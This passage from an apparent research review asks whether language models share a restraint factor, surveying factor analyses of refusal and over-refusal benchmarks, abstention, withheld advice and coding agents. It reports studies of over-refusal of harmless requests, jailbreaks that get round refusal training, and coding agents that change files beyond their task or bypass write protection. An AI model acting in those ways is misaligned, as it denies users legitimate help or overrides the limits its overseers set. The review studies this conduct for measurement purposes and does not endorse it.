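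Compared with neutral text, the advice on inhibitory control helped the inhibitory control tasks only 0.4 percentage points more than the others (interval −4.1 to 4.9). The working memory advice was more selective, helping the working memory tasks 4.5 points more than the others (0.6 to 9.0). Selectivity averaged 2.0 points across all five kinds of advice, but it did not help predict the effects in an unseen family. On average, the models scored 0.8 points lower with the advice than with no added text. A model may ignore advice to rehearse a rule, so the result for the inhibitory control tasks is only weak evidence against a shared ability.

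### How large an effect the study could miss

In simulations for the current version, the interval for the prediction gain excluded zero in only 26 of 100 data sets. By that criterion, the study would usually miss groups of the simulated strength. The comparison with random groupings was more sensitive, so the 14.62% figure deserves more weight than the interval around the gain.

CogArena used simulations to estimate how often its test would detect groups of different strengths. The simulated scores for 55 models were generated from a general factor and five group factors, and the test checked whether tasks in the same group correlated more strongly than tasks in different groups. It detected the groups in 92% of the simulated data sets when the group factors added .15 to every within-group correlation, in 42% when they added .10, and in 1% when they added .05.

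In these simulations, all five groups were real. Suppose instead that only the control group is real, and that its tasks correlate with each other by an extra .20, as the restraint tests did in the clustered matrix at the start. The 13 tasks make 11 within-group pairs, and only three of these are control pairs, so the average extra correlation is about .055. The overall test would probably miss it. The null result is therefore compatible with a restraint factor of that size alongside four groups that aren't real.

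The CogArena simulations also showed that if all the tasks share a skill specific to text, such as understanding unusual written instructions, the correlations look exactly like those from general ability. Testing more models would not separate the two, so the general dimension in a text-only battery may partly reflect skill at handling text tests.

The result is also limited because the panel contains no closed models and no reasoning model above 14 billion parameters. Reasoning greatly reduced flanker interference in de Langis and colleagues' study, so inhibitory control could be structured differently among large reasoning models.

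The paper does not report the three correlations among Stroop, flanker and go/no-go across the 54 models, which would be the most useful numbers for this question. Hou and colleagues say that the models' replies "will be released upon publication". Anyone could then score Stroop and flanker by interference, estimate general capability from the other ten tasks, and check whether the three control tasks still correlate after adjusting for that estimate.

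If the 54 models provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, a remaining correlation of .33, as in the clustered matrix, would have a 95% interval from just above zero to .59. Even a restraint factor of that size would be barely detectable in this sample.

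## Factor analyses of refusal and over-refusal

Developers train language models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. The user prompts the model for an answer, and the right response is to withhold it, much as on a no-go trial. The opposite error is over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. (Abstention is a different kind of holding back, in which a model declines because the question has no answer or the model does not know it.)

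Researchers have scored well over a hundred models on several refusal benchmarks at once, so they have more data to look for a refusal factor than most studies of conflict tests provide. It is harder to tell whether such a factor is inhibitory control.

### Safety scores and capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component of the results, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as a capability score. They correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

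Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. The correlation was .82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, and .81 for TruthfulQA, one of the few benchmarks in the capability studies that seem to require some restraint. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer, fell as capability rose (−.67).

Refusal scores did not rise with capability. Ren and colleagues sent the models harmful requests using three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training) and counted how often the attacks failed. Resistance to the three kinds correlated with capability at −.31, −.43 and −.28. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −.63 to .08, so more capable models may have been no worse at resisting, but they were probably not much better.

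Ren and colleagues included no over-refusal benchmark, so a model that refused every request would have resisted every jailbreak. Their result suggests that refusal does not depend only on capability, but it can't show whether the models that refused more were better at recognising harmful requests or just refused more requests of every kind.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest factor analysis of safety benchmarks so far. They collected answers from 192 chat models on eight benchmarks, and 134 had a valid score on every retained item. They used item response theory to estimate each model's standing on each benchmark. This method uses the same logistic curve as Zhou and colleagues' method, but estimates each item's difficulty and steepness from the models' answers rather than from ratings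 of the item. They then factor-analysed the 134 models' standings on the eight benchmarks, using oblimin rotation.

A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fit badly (RMSEA = .32). A two-factor model explained 69% (CFI = .88), and a three-factor model explained 77% (CFI = .97). The researchers chose the three-factor model and named its factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

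| Benchmark | What it rewards | How replies are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, negatively |
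| TruthfulQA | True answers | Text similarity | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | String match | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness has the best support. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at .89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −.67 and −.77. Models that refused harmful requests more often therefore also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A single dimension fitted directly to the answers on about 5,000 items showed the same pattern, with loadings of .92 for HarmBench, .90 for SORRY-Bench and −.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

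The other two factors are less secure because each rests on two benchmarks. The standard version of parallel analysis kept only two factors, and two factors also had the best BIC in the item-level analysis. No number of factors gave an RMSEA that met the usual standard for good fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two dimensions and that they can't tell from their data whether there is a third. They also caution that their factor names summarise the loadings and are "not necessarily validated constructs".

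The factor names fit some of the benchmarks poorly. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors. Do-Not-Answer loads with TruthfulQA on the truthfulness factor, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (.01).

The factors match the scoring methods. All four benchmarks that use a language model as judge load on the strictness factor, and the only two that use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the reply, make up the contextual harm factor. If some models refuse in unusual words, string matching will miss their refusals on both benchmarks, and the two sets of scores will correlate for that reason alone. Scoring could also contribute to the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A judge that mistakes one model's hedged answers for refusals will raise that model's score on HarmBench and lower its score on OR-Bench-Hard.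 Such errors probably explain only a small part of correlations as strong as −.7, but the study can't rule them out.

The models are also far from independent, since the 192 include 36 Qwen models from Alibaba and 19 models from Mistral.

The study's main limitation as evidence for a separate restraint factor is that it includes no capability benchmarks, so it can't show whether refusal strictness is separate from general capability. TruthfulQA, which correlated at .81 with capability in Ren and colleagues' study, might serve as a rough substitute, but the evidence from it is mixed. Its factor was unrelated to strictness, although one of the strictness benchmarks, AHB, correlated at −.56 with TruthfulQA.

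### Strictness and skill

Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 70% and 5%. On HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, the strict model would look much better at holding back. A signal detection analysis leads to a different conclusion because it also counts responses to harmless requests. If answering a request is treated like pressing the button in a go/no-go task, the hit rate is the share of harmless requests a model answers, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmful ones it answers.

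| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 95% | 70% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 40% | 5% |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 1.90 | 2.17 |
| Response threshold, $c$ | 0.70 | −0.56 |

The lenient model refuses less but is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The strict model refuses more harmful requests only because of its threshold. With its $d'$ of 1.90 and the lenient model's threshold, it would refuse about 65% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, both worse than the lenient model's rates.

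This doesn't make the lenient model safer. A developer may reasonably prefer the strict model if answering one harmful request does far more damage than refusing many harmless ones. But that preference rests on a judgement about which error does more harm, and the strict model's higher refusal score is not evidence of greater skill.

The sign of a correlation shows which of the two varies more across models. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the two benchmark scores, converted with $z$, are

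$$z(\text{refuses harmful}) = \frac{d'}{2} + c \qquad\qquad z(\text{answers harmless}) = \frac{d'}{2} - c$$

Better discrimination raises both scores, while a stricter threshold raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. If $d'$ and $c$ are uncorrelated across models, the correlation between the two scores is

$$r = \frac{\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(d') - \mathrm{Var}(c)}{\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(d') + \mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

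It would be 1 if models differed only in discrimination and −1 if they differed only in threshold. The correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, between −.67 and −.77, imply that threshold accounts for roughly 85% of the variance in each score. The estimate is crude, since the harmful and harmless requests come from different benchmarks and models may be better at judging one set than the other. Even so, a factor that reflected skill should load positively on both kinds of benchmark, because both reward the right response. The strictness factor has opposite signs, as a response threshold would. (Caution was also what people carried from task to task in Hedge and colleagues' analysis.)

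Models may still differ in skill, and the contextual harm factor could reflect some of that difference. The factor correlated at .65 with refusal strictness, but AdvBench and Health-ORSC did not show the same trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard. Models might do well on these two benchmarks by recognising harm rather than by refusing more requests overall. This is only a possibility, because it rests on two benchmarks, both scored by string matching.

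Even $d'$ would be an imperfect measure of inhibitory control here. A model can answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, which is a failure of understanding. It can also answer because its developer permits requests that the benchmark counts as harmful. A Stroop item has an agreed right answer, but developers have different policies on topics such as medical advice and violent fiction. A model that follows its own developer's policy perfectly could get a low $d'$ on another organisation's benchmark.

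It is also unclear which response is habitual. A base model continues almost any text, so refusing might require it to suppress an answer. After heavy safety training, a word such as "kill" may prompt a refusal, which the model has to suppress to explain how to close a program. In that case, over-refusal would be the failure of inhibitory control. Testing a model on such words in obviously harmless contexts, in line with the earlier check on tempting responses, could reveal which habit it has.

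### One trait or two

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) included the capability benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues left out. They collected results for 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or over-refusal. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best models barely differed from the median model and four whose scores depended too much on answer format, leaving 48.

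Benchmarks for the same capability concept usually ranked the models similarly, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks for other capability concepts. Refusal benchmarks agreed less consistently with each other, and some correlations between them were close to zero or negative. Refusal and over-refusal were strongly inversely related, as in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data. This held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

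Desai and colleagues also used individual answers from 37 of the benchmarks to test whether two benchmarks measure one trait or two. They hid 20% of the answers, fitted two versions of an item response theory model to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden answers. One version gave each language model a single trait score, $\theta$, for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate score for each. Using separate scores raised AUC by an average of .021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks, .010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks, and .062 for pairs with one of each, the largest gain for any pairing of concepts.

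This looks like evidence for two traits, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put both kinds of benchmark on one factor. The difference could come from the equations. Desai and colleagues used a version in which the curve rises equally steeply for every item, so a higher standing always makes a pass more likely and can't raise a model's score on harmful requests while lowering it on harmless ones. The strict model in the example passes 95% of harmful items and 60% of harmless ones, and the lenient model passes 70% and 95%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the lenient model has the higher total, so the single-standing version would wrongly predict that it does better on the harmful items too.

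Two standings determine this prediction even if the models differ only in their threshold for refusing. Desai and colleagues recognise the problem and reverse the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't describe doing the same for over-refusal. If reversing the over-refusal scores removed most of the .062, a single trait with two opposite ends would be enough to explain the result. Their result still shows that refusal and over-refusal scores are not interchangeable measures of one skill.

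### Distance from capability

The evidence that over-refusal is separate from capability is better. Desai and colleagues compared the average absolute correlation of OR-Bench, the benchmark behind OR-Bench-Hard, with other over-refusal benchmarks and with capability benchmarks. The correlations with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension were smaller by .52 to .62, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. Since no correlation can exceed 1, OR-Bench's average absolute correlation with any of the three can't be larger than .48.

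When Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, the smallest gap was .38 among older models and .36 among newer ones. After the split, the intervals included zero, which they attribute to the smaller samples. When scored by accuracy, BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. This fits Burnell and colleagues' finding that BBQ loads on their reasoning factor, and is another reason not to count it as a test of restraint.

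Desai and colleagues did not control for general capability when comparing the benchmarks, and they suggest that future work should. Even so, their results and those of Ren and colleagues make it unlikely that refusal strictness mainly reflects general capability. The three studies suggest that some restraint scores share variation that capability does not explain, but this appears to be mostly due to a shared response threshold.

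The data that Desai and colleagues released would allow a more direct test. Three of their benchmarks, OR-Bench, XSTest and SGXSTest, contain both harmful and harmless requests, so anyone could calculate $d'$ and $c$ for each model on each benchmark. If refusal involves a general skill, $d'$ should correlate across the three after adjusting for capability. A positive result would need confirmation with other formats, because XSTest and SGXSTest have similar designs and the same language model judged the responses to all three benchmarks.

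### The effect of answer format

Desai and colleagues found that answer format predicted the correlations between benchmarks better than concept did. For each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they used regression to predict the correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free responses scored by exact match, and free responses scored by a language model), the coefficient was .275 for format and .138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a language-model judge, the coefficient was .526 for format and −.058 for concept.

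This comparison can't fully separate format from concept. All the refusal benchmarks except one used a language-model judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so the benchmarks that used a judge were almost the same set as those that measured refusal. Much of the correlation among refusal benchmarks could therefore be attributed to format even if they correlate because they measure refusal.

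The exception was the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, a safety benchmark, where the model picks one of two options. Scores on this part clustered with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal benchmarks, and correlated at about .50 with a law-school reasoning test and a synthetic reasoning test. The model doesn't have to withhold an answer when it picks an option, so this test may measure whether it knows what is unsafe. Ren and colleagues similarly found that scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, tracked capability, while scores for sycophancy, which is a behaviour, did not.

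However, individual answers were easier to predict when each model had separate standings on SG-Bench's multiple-choice part and a reasoning test, rather than one shared standing. Predictions improved by .030 and .035 for the two reasoning tests, compared with .012 for a typical pair of capability benchmarks. So the multiple-choice part doesn't appear to be just another reasoning test.

Bias benchmarks provide a clearer example of a format effect. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks. To separate a restraint factor from a format factor, researchers would need to test each kind of restraint in several formats, and test other abilities in each of those same formats.

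### Capability and propensity

A response threshold is closer to a propensity, or what a system tends to do, than to a capability. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two more precisely by what changes the behaviour. A capability shows in how performance changes with task demands, such as the number of digits in a sum, while a propensity shows in how behaviour changes with incentives, such as whether the user seems malicious or the model has reason to think someone is monitoring it.

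Researchers could separately vary how hard a harmful request is to recognise and how much pressure the user applies. They could first disguise the request while keeping the user's tone the same. They could then leave the request plain and add pressure, for example by having the user insist that refusing would be cruel. If pressure shifted only the response criterion, $c$, it would affect the model's willingness to answer. If it lowered sensitivity, $d'$, the model would be getting worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is closer to a failure of inhibitory control.

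A temptation can be both a demand and an incentive, so inhibitory control is hard to assign to either category. The printed word in a Stroop test makes the right answer harder to give, while an insistent user gives the model a reason to choose the wrong one. Voudouris and colleagues allow for this kind of difficulty, saying that demands and incentives may not be the only useful way to divide up the context.

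They also object to inferring traits from patterns in scores alone, because this doesn't identify what causes the behaviour. The objection applies to refusal strictness, a factor found in a study of which Voudouris is also a senior author. The factor shows which models refuse more, but not which features of a request lead them to refuse.

Propensities also need a different equation. More capability never hurts in the usual model, but both too much and too little caution can. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item a band of suitable levels, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and multiply two logistic curves:

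$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first curve rises as the propensity $\theta$ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as $\theta$ passes the upper limit. The constant $A$ makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band, and $a'$ makes the edges steeper when the band is narrow. For a band from −1 to 1 with a basic steepness of 1, the probability of success is 100% at 0, about 57% at either limit and 7% at −2 or 2.

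One example is a model with a preference for red that has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The second choice has a wider band of preference strengths that still lead to the right answer, but an unbiased model should succeed at both.

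If an item has no upper limit, the second curve is always 1 and the equation becomes the ordinary one for a capability. Items in a benchmark of only harmful requests have no upper limit, because more caution never lowers the score. Harmless requests add an upper limit, so the best level of caution on a mixed benchmark is intermediate.

The band alone can't fully describe the strict and lenient models, because it places each model on one scale of caution and implies that any model in the middle of an item's band will succeed. A model with the right amount of caution can still fail if it doesn't recognise a harmful request, so a full account of refusal also needs a measure of skill.

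Of the four propensities that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured, the closest to refusal is ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give answers beyond what one knows, with prudence at the other end of the scale. They used seven system prompts to push 12 models toward one end or the other. The measured propensity followed the prompts closely, with correlations of at least .89 in 11 of the models. If a prompt can shift refusal as easily, a model's position on the strictness factor may depend partly on the instructions it had during the test.

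They also checked whether propensities help predict success on six existing benchmarks. For each question, a classifier received ratings on Zhou and colleagues' 18 capability scales, with or without ratings for three propensities. Adding the propensities raised the AUC by .019 on benchmarks the classifier had not seen (p = .007), but by only .0015 on new questions from familiar benchmarks (not significant). The gain is small, but it suggests that propensities carry some information that the capability ratings lack.

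*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including conscientiousness and temporal discounting (the tendency to prefer smaller rewards now to larger ones later). None of the 28 scales measures refusal or inhibitory control. So far, Romero, Li and colleagues have checked only whether a language model rating the items recovers their intended bands. The model matched both limits of the band exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. They have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities, so it can't show whether different kinds of caution are correlated.

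## Other ways of holding back, and whether they go together

Refusal strictness is the best-measured restraint factor in language models, and it looks mostly like a response threshold. But models may also hold back by admitting that a question has no answer, withholding advice, leaving something out of a reply, or leaving a user's files alone. Most studies examine only one kind of restraint, so they can't directly test whether these go together. They do show whether models keep the same ranking when the test changes, as we would expect if there were a general factor.

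### Questions that have no good answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether 20 models abstain on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that never answered would score 100%, but the datasets also contain answerable questions, and most of the models' abstentions were appropriate. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable facts to nearly zero on medical questions with missing details. No model did best on every dataset. OpenAI's o1, for example, beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises but not in general.

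The relation between abstention and capability also varied. More accurate models abstained more often on school arithmetic problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training. If capability correlates at .50 with one kind of abstention and −.50 with the other, that alone would produce a correlation of −.25 between them. This could hide a shared ability to abstain unless the analysis controls for capability.

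Model size made almost no difference to average recall among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better, so the effect of size may depend on the models and questions. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

Training models to reason had a clearer effect on abstention. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, often because they invented the missing information. Reasoning also improved scores on the flanker test, so mixing reasoning and ordinary models in one sample could by itself produce a negative correlation between flanker and abstention scores.

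### Advice nobody asked for

People who describe a personal problem often want someone to listen rather than solve it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, measured whether models can hold back advice in such conversations. They tested 49 models from eight families in three-turn conversations about grief, loneliness and similar troubles, with another model playing the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the replies from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including restraint in giving advice.

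Newer models mostly did as well as their predecessors or better, but GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on advice restraint (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17). Its average across all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 points on advice restraint. Huang and colleagues give conflicting counts of how many other generations improved substantially. They also call advice restraint the weakest quality of every leading model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on it (9.17) than on the other five qualities in their scoreboard.

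Among 15 Qwen models, overall quality of emotional support correlated at .80 with model generation and .57 with parameter count. Both correlations are for overall quality, so they do not show how closely restraint in giving advice follows capability.

GPT-5 held back more when instructed to reflect and validate rather than advise unless asked. Its restraint score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's usual level. Scores from two judges from other developers showed smaller but still significant gains of 1.67 and 1.50. The drop from GPT-4.1 therefore seems to reflect GPT-5's default behavior, which is closer to a propensity than to a lost ability. In the abstention study, a system prompt describing when not to answer similarly raised recall without a significant loss of precision.

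The ratings are weak evidence for a restraint factor. One principal component explained 71% of the variance across the nine qualities, possibly because the same judge rated them all from the same conversations. Across 50 models, a simple measure of how often replies contained unsolicited advice correlated at only −.34 with the judge's restraint ratings. All the scenarios were about emotional support, so a model that never gave advice might also have scored well.

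### Leaving things out on instruction

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, gave six models questions from six benchmarks, with each model's thinking mode off or at its lowest setting. In one condition, they added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The table shows how many replies still contained visible reasoning.

| Question type | Thinking off | With the added instruction |
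|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The tempting response in a Stroop test is wrong, but reasoning when told not to helps a model answer correctly. On the open-ended questions, the instruction not to reason lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled. A model that keeps reasoning may therefore do so because it can't solve the problem otherwise, rather than because it can't break a habit.

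Answer format also had a large effect. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 10.5% of a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the questions, the model gave a bare answer to 62.5% of the yes/no versions and none of the open-ended ones.

More capable models were not consistently better at giving a bare answer. With thinking turned off and no further instruction, the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave a bare answer less often than the one with 32 billion in all three subject areas that Lei and colleagues compared. Six models are too few to say much about the correlation with capability.

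In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that scores on two suppression tasks correlated at .74 with each other across twelve models. Their average correlation with scores on tasks that required additions or changes of style was −.29.

### Agents that do more than they were asked

Coding agents can run commands and edit files, so they can overstep a request through their actions as well as their words. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 harmless tasks that an agent could complete without touching anything outside the task's scope. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder should delete the obvious rubbish but not the only backup of important credentials. They ran about 7,500 trials with four agent products and six underlying models. Three of the models ran in all four products, and the table shows how often those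 three overstepped.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Much of the restraint in these scores comes from the software around the model. Sonnet was the least restrained of the three models in Claude Code and the most restrained in Codex CLI, so a correlation between excess action and some other restraint score could be positive in one product and negative in another. OpenHands had by far the lowest rates of excess action, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the way it asks before continuing. It still completed about 75% of tasks, slightly more than the other products.

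Lim and Neo (2026), *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found that the situation mattered more than the model. They took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one as the user, steering it towards one of three situations. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in every combination of session and situation, for a total of 900 trials.

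DeepSeek used a colleague's access most often (the range across models was 1 to 6% of trials), Kimi most often changed files when the user had only asked questions (6 to 31%), and GPT-5.6 Terra most often got around a file's write protection (87 to 94%). These differing rankings are only weak evidence against a general trait, because random rankings would put a different model first in each situation 22% of the time. The models also had little room to differ in the access and write-protection situations, where nearly all trials had the same outcome.

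An explicit rule against changing protected files separated the models better. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek never got around the protection, while Kimi still did so in 13 of 100 trials. The first two may have earlier mistaken the protection for a fault to repair. Kimi's remaining failures are closer to a lack of inhibitory control, since at least some came after the model had acknowledged the rule.

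### Forbidden concepts inside the model

Psychologists found that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Two studies test for a similar effect in language models. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models 5,000 prompts, each with an instruction not to mention a certain word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured how likely each model was to produce that word next.

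The forbidden word was generally more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler texts. Simple repetition could explain part of this, because the instruction contains the word. The effect did not grow steadily with model size, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or none. Models that distinguished more sharply between neutral and negative statements about a concept tended to show a longer-lasting effect (r = .44), but with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.32 to .85.

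Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers to detect 17 kinds of concept in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated part of the analysis on two other models. They analysed only the suppressed replies that never named the forbidden concept.

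The classifiers still detected the forbidden concept. Their scores were generally highest when the prompt asked for the concept, somewhat lower when the prompt forbade it, and much lower when the prompt never mentioned it. This falls short of a full white-bear effect, in which forbidding a concept would make it more active than asking for it. Replies to prompts that forbade the concept were also slightly closer to it in meaning than replies to prompts that never mentioned it (d = 0.23).

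These models complied even though the concept was active, so an active concept does not show a failure of restraint. They may need to represent the concept to avoid it, much as a person in a go/no-go task has to remember which colour means "don't press". A measure of how active the concept is would therefore be a poor substitute for a restraint score.

### A shared direction for abstention

Researchers can also compare two kinds of restraint inside one model. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* for three kinds of unanswerable question: those with missing evidence, those with false premises, and unsolvable mathematics problems. For each kind, they subtracted the model's average activation on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones to get a direction in activation space.

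The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between the three directions ranged from .24 to .57. A single shared direction captured 55 to 67% of their combined squared length. If all three pairs have the same cosine $c$, that share is

$$\frac{1 + 2c}{3}$$

so three directions at right angles would give 33%, and cosines of .40 would give 60%. The three kinds of abstention therefore overlap but are not the same.

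Moving a model's activations along the shared direction made it abstain on 78 to 100% of questions it had previously answered. Moving them by the same amount in a random direction made it abstain on at most 13%. The effect also carried over to a set of trivia questions not used to find the direction.

Lim and colleagues then compared this direction with one for refusal, which they derived from harmful and harmless requests. The cosine similarities ranged from .25 to .68, so the two directions overlap partly, and much more in some models than in others. Pushing activations toward abstention mostly led models to mention uncertainty or missing information, while pushing them toward refusal led models to mention safety. Lim and colleagues conclude that abstention and refusal are distinct but not independent. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the refusal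 direction may partly reflect differences in topic.

### One model or many

A shared direction and a factor answer different questions. Let $v_A^{(i)}$ and $v_R^{(i)}$ be the directions for abstention and refusal in model $i$, and let $A_i$ and $R_i$ be that model's scores on tests of the two. The two quantities are

$$\cos\!\big(v_A^{(i)}, v_R^{(i)}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{corr}(A_i, R_i)$$

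Comparing prompts within a model gives a separate cosine for each model, but there is only one correlation for the whole sample because it comes from comparing the models with each other.

Suppose abstention and refusal use the same direction in every model, so the cosine between their directions is always 1. Developers could still decide separately how much unanswerable questions and harmful requests activate it. One model might abstain on 90% of unanswerable questions and refuse 40% of harmful requests, while another does the reverse. Across many such models, the two rates could be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

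Abstention and refusal scores can also correlate across models without a shared mechanism. If the two behaviors use unrelated directions, but cautious developers train their models to do both and other developers train for neither, the scores will correlate strongly and factor analysis could find a restraint factor. Evidence about directions within models therefore can't replace evidence about correlations across models, or vice versa. The three models in Lim and colleagues' main analysis are too few to estimate the correlation.

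Nobody appears to have published a comparison across models for most pairs of restraint measures. The table lists the main pairs that researchers have compared, followed by pairs for which no comparison turned up.

| Pair of measures | Models | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests on two benchmarks (HarmBench and SORRY-Bench) | 134 | .89 | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
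| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 134 | −.67 to −.77 | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
| Refusing harmful requests (AHB) and resisting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 134 | −.56 | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
| Resisting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and stereotyped guesses (BBQ) | 29 | .96 | Burnell and colleagues |
| Two suppression tasks | 12 | .74 | Van Deventer and colleagues |
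| Card sorting and a change of task mid-conversation | 10 | .24 | Haznitrama and colleagues |
| Letter flanker and number flanker | 108 | "High", no figure given | Luo and colleagues |
| Stroop, flanker and go/no-go | 54 | Only as part of a wider average | Hou and colleagues |
| Different kinds of abstention | – | None found | – |
| Abstention and refusal | – | None found | – |
| Withheld advice and either abstention or refusal | – | None found | – |
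| Stroop or go/no-go and refusal, abstention or withheld advice | – | None found | – |
| Leaving out reasoning and any other kind of restraint | – | None found | – |
| Excess action by agents and any other kind of restraint | – | None found | – |
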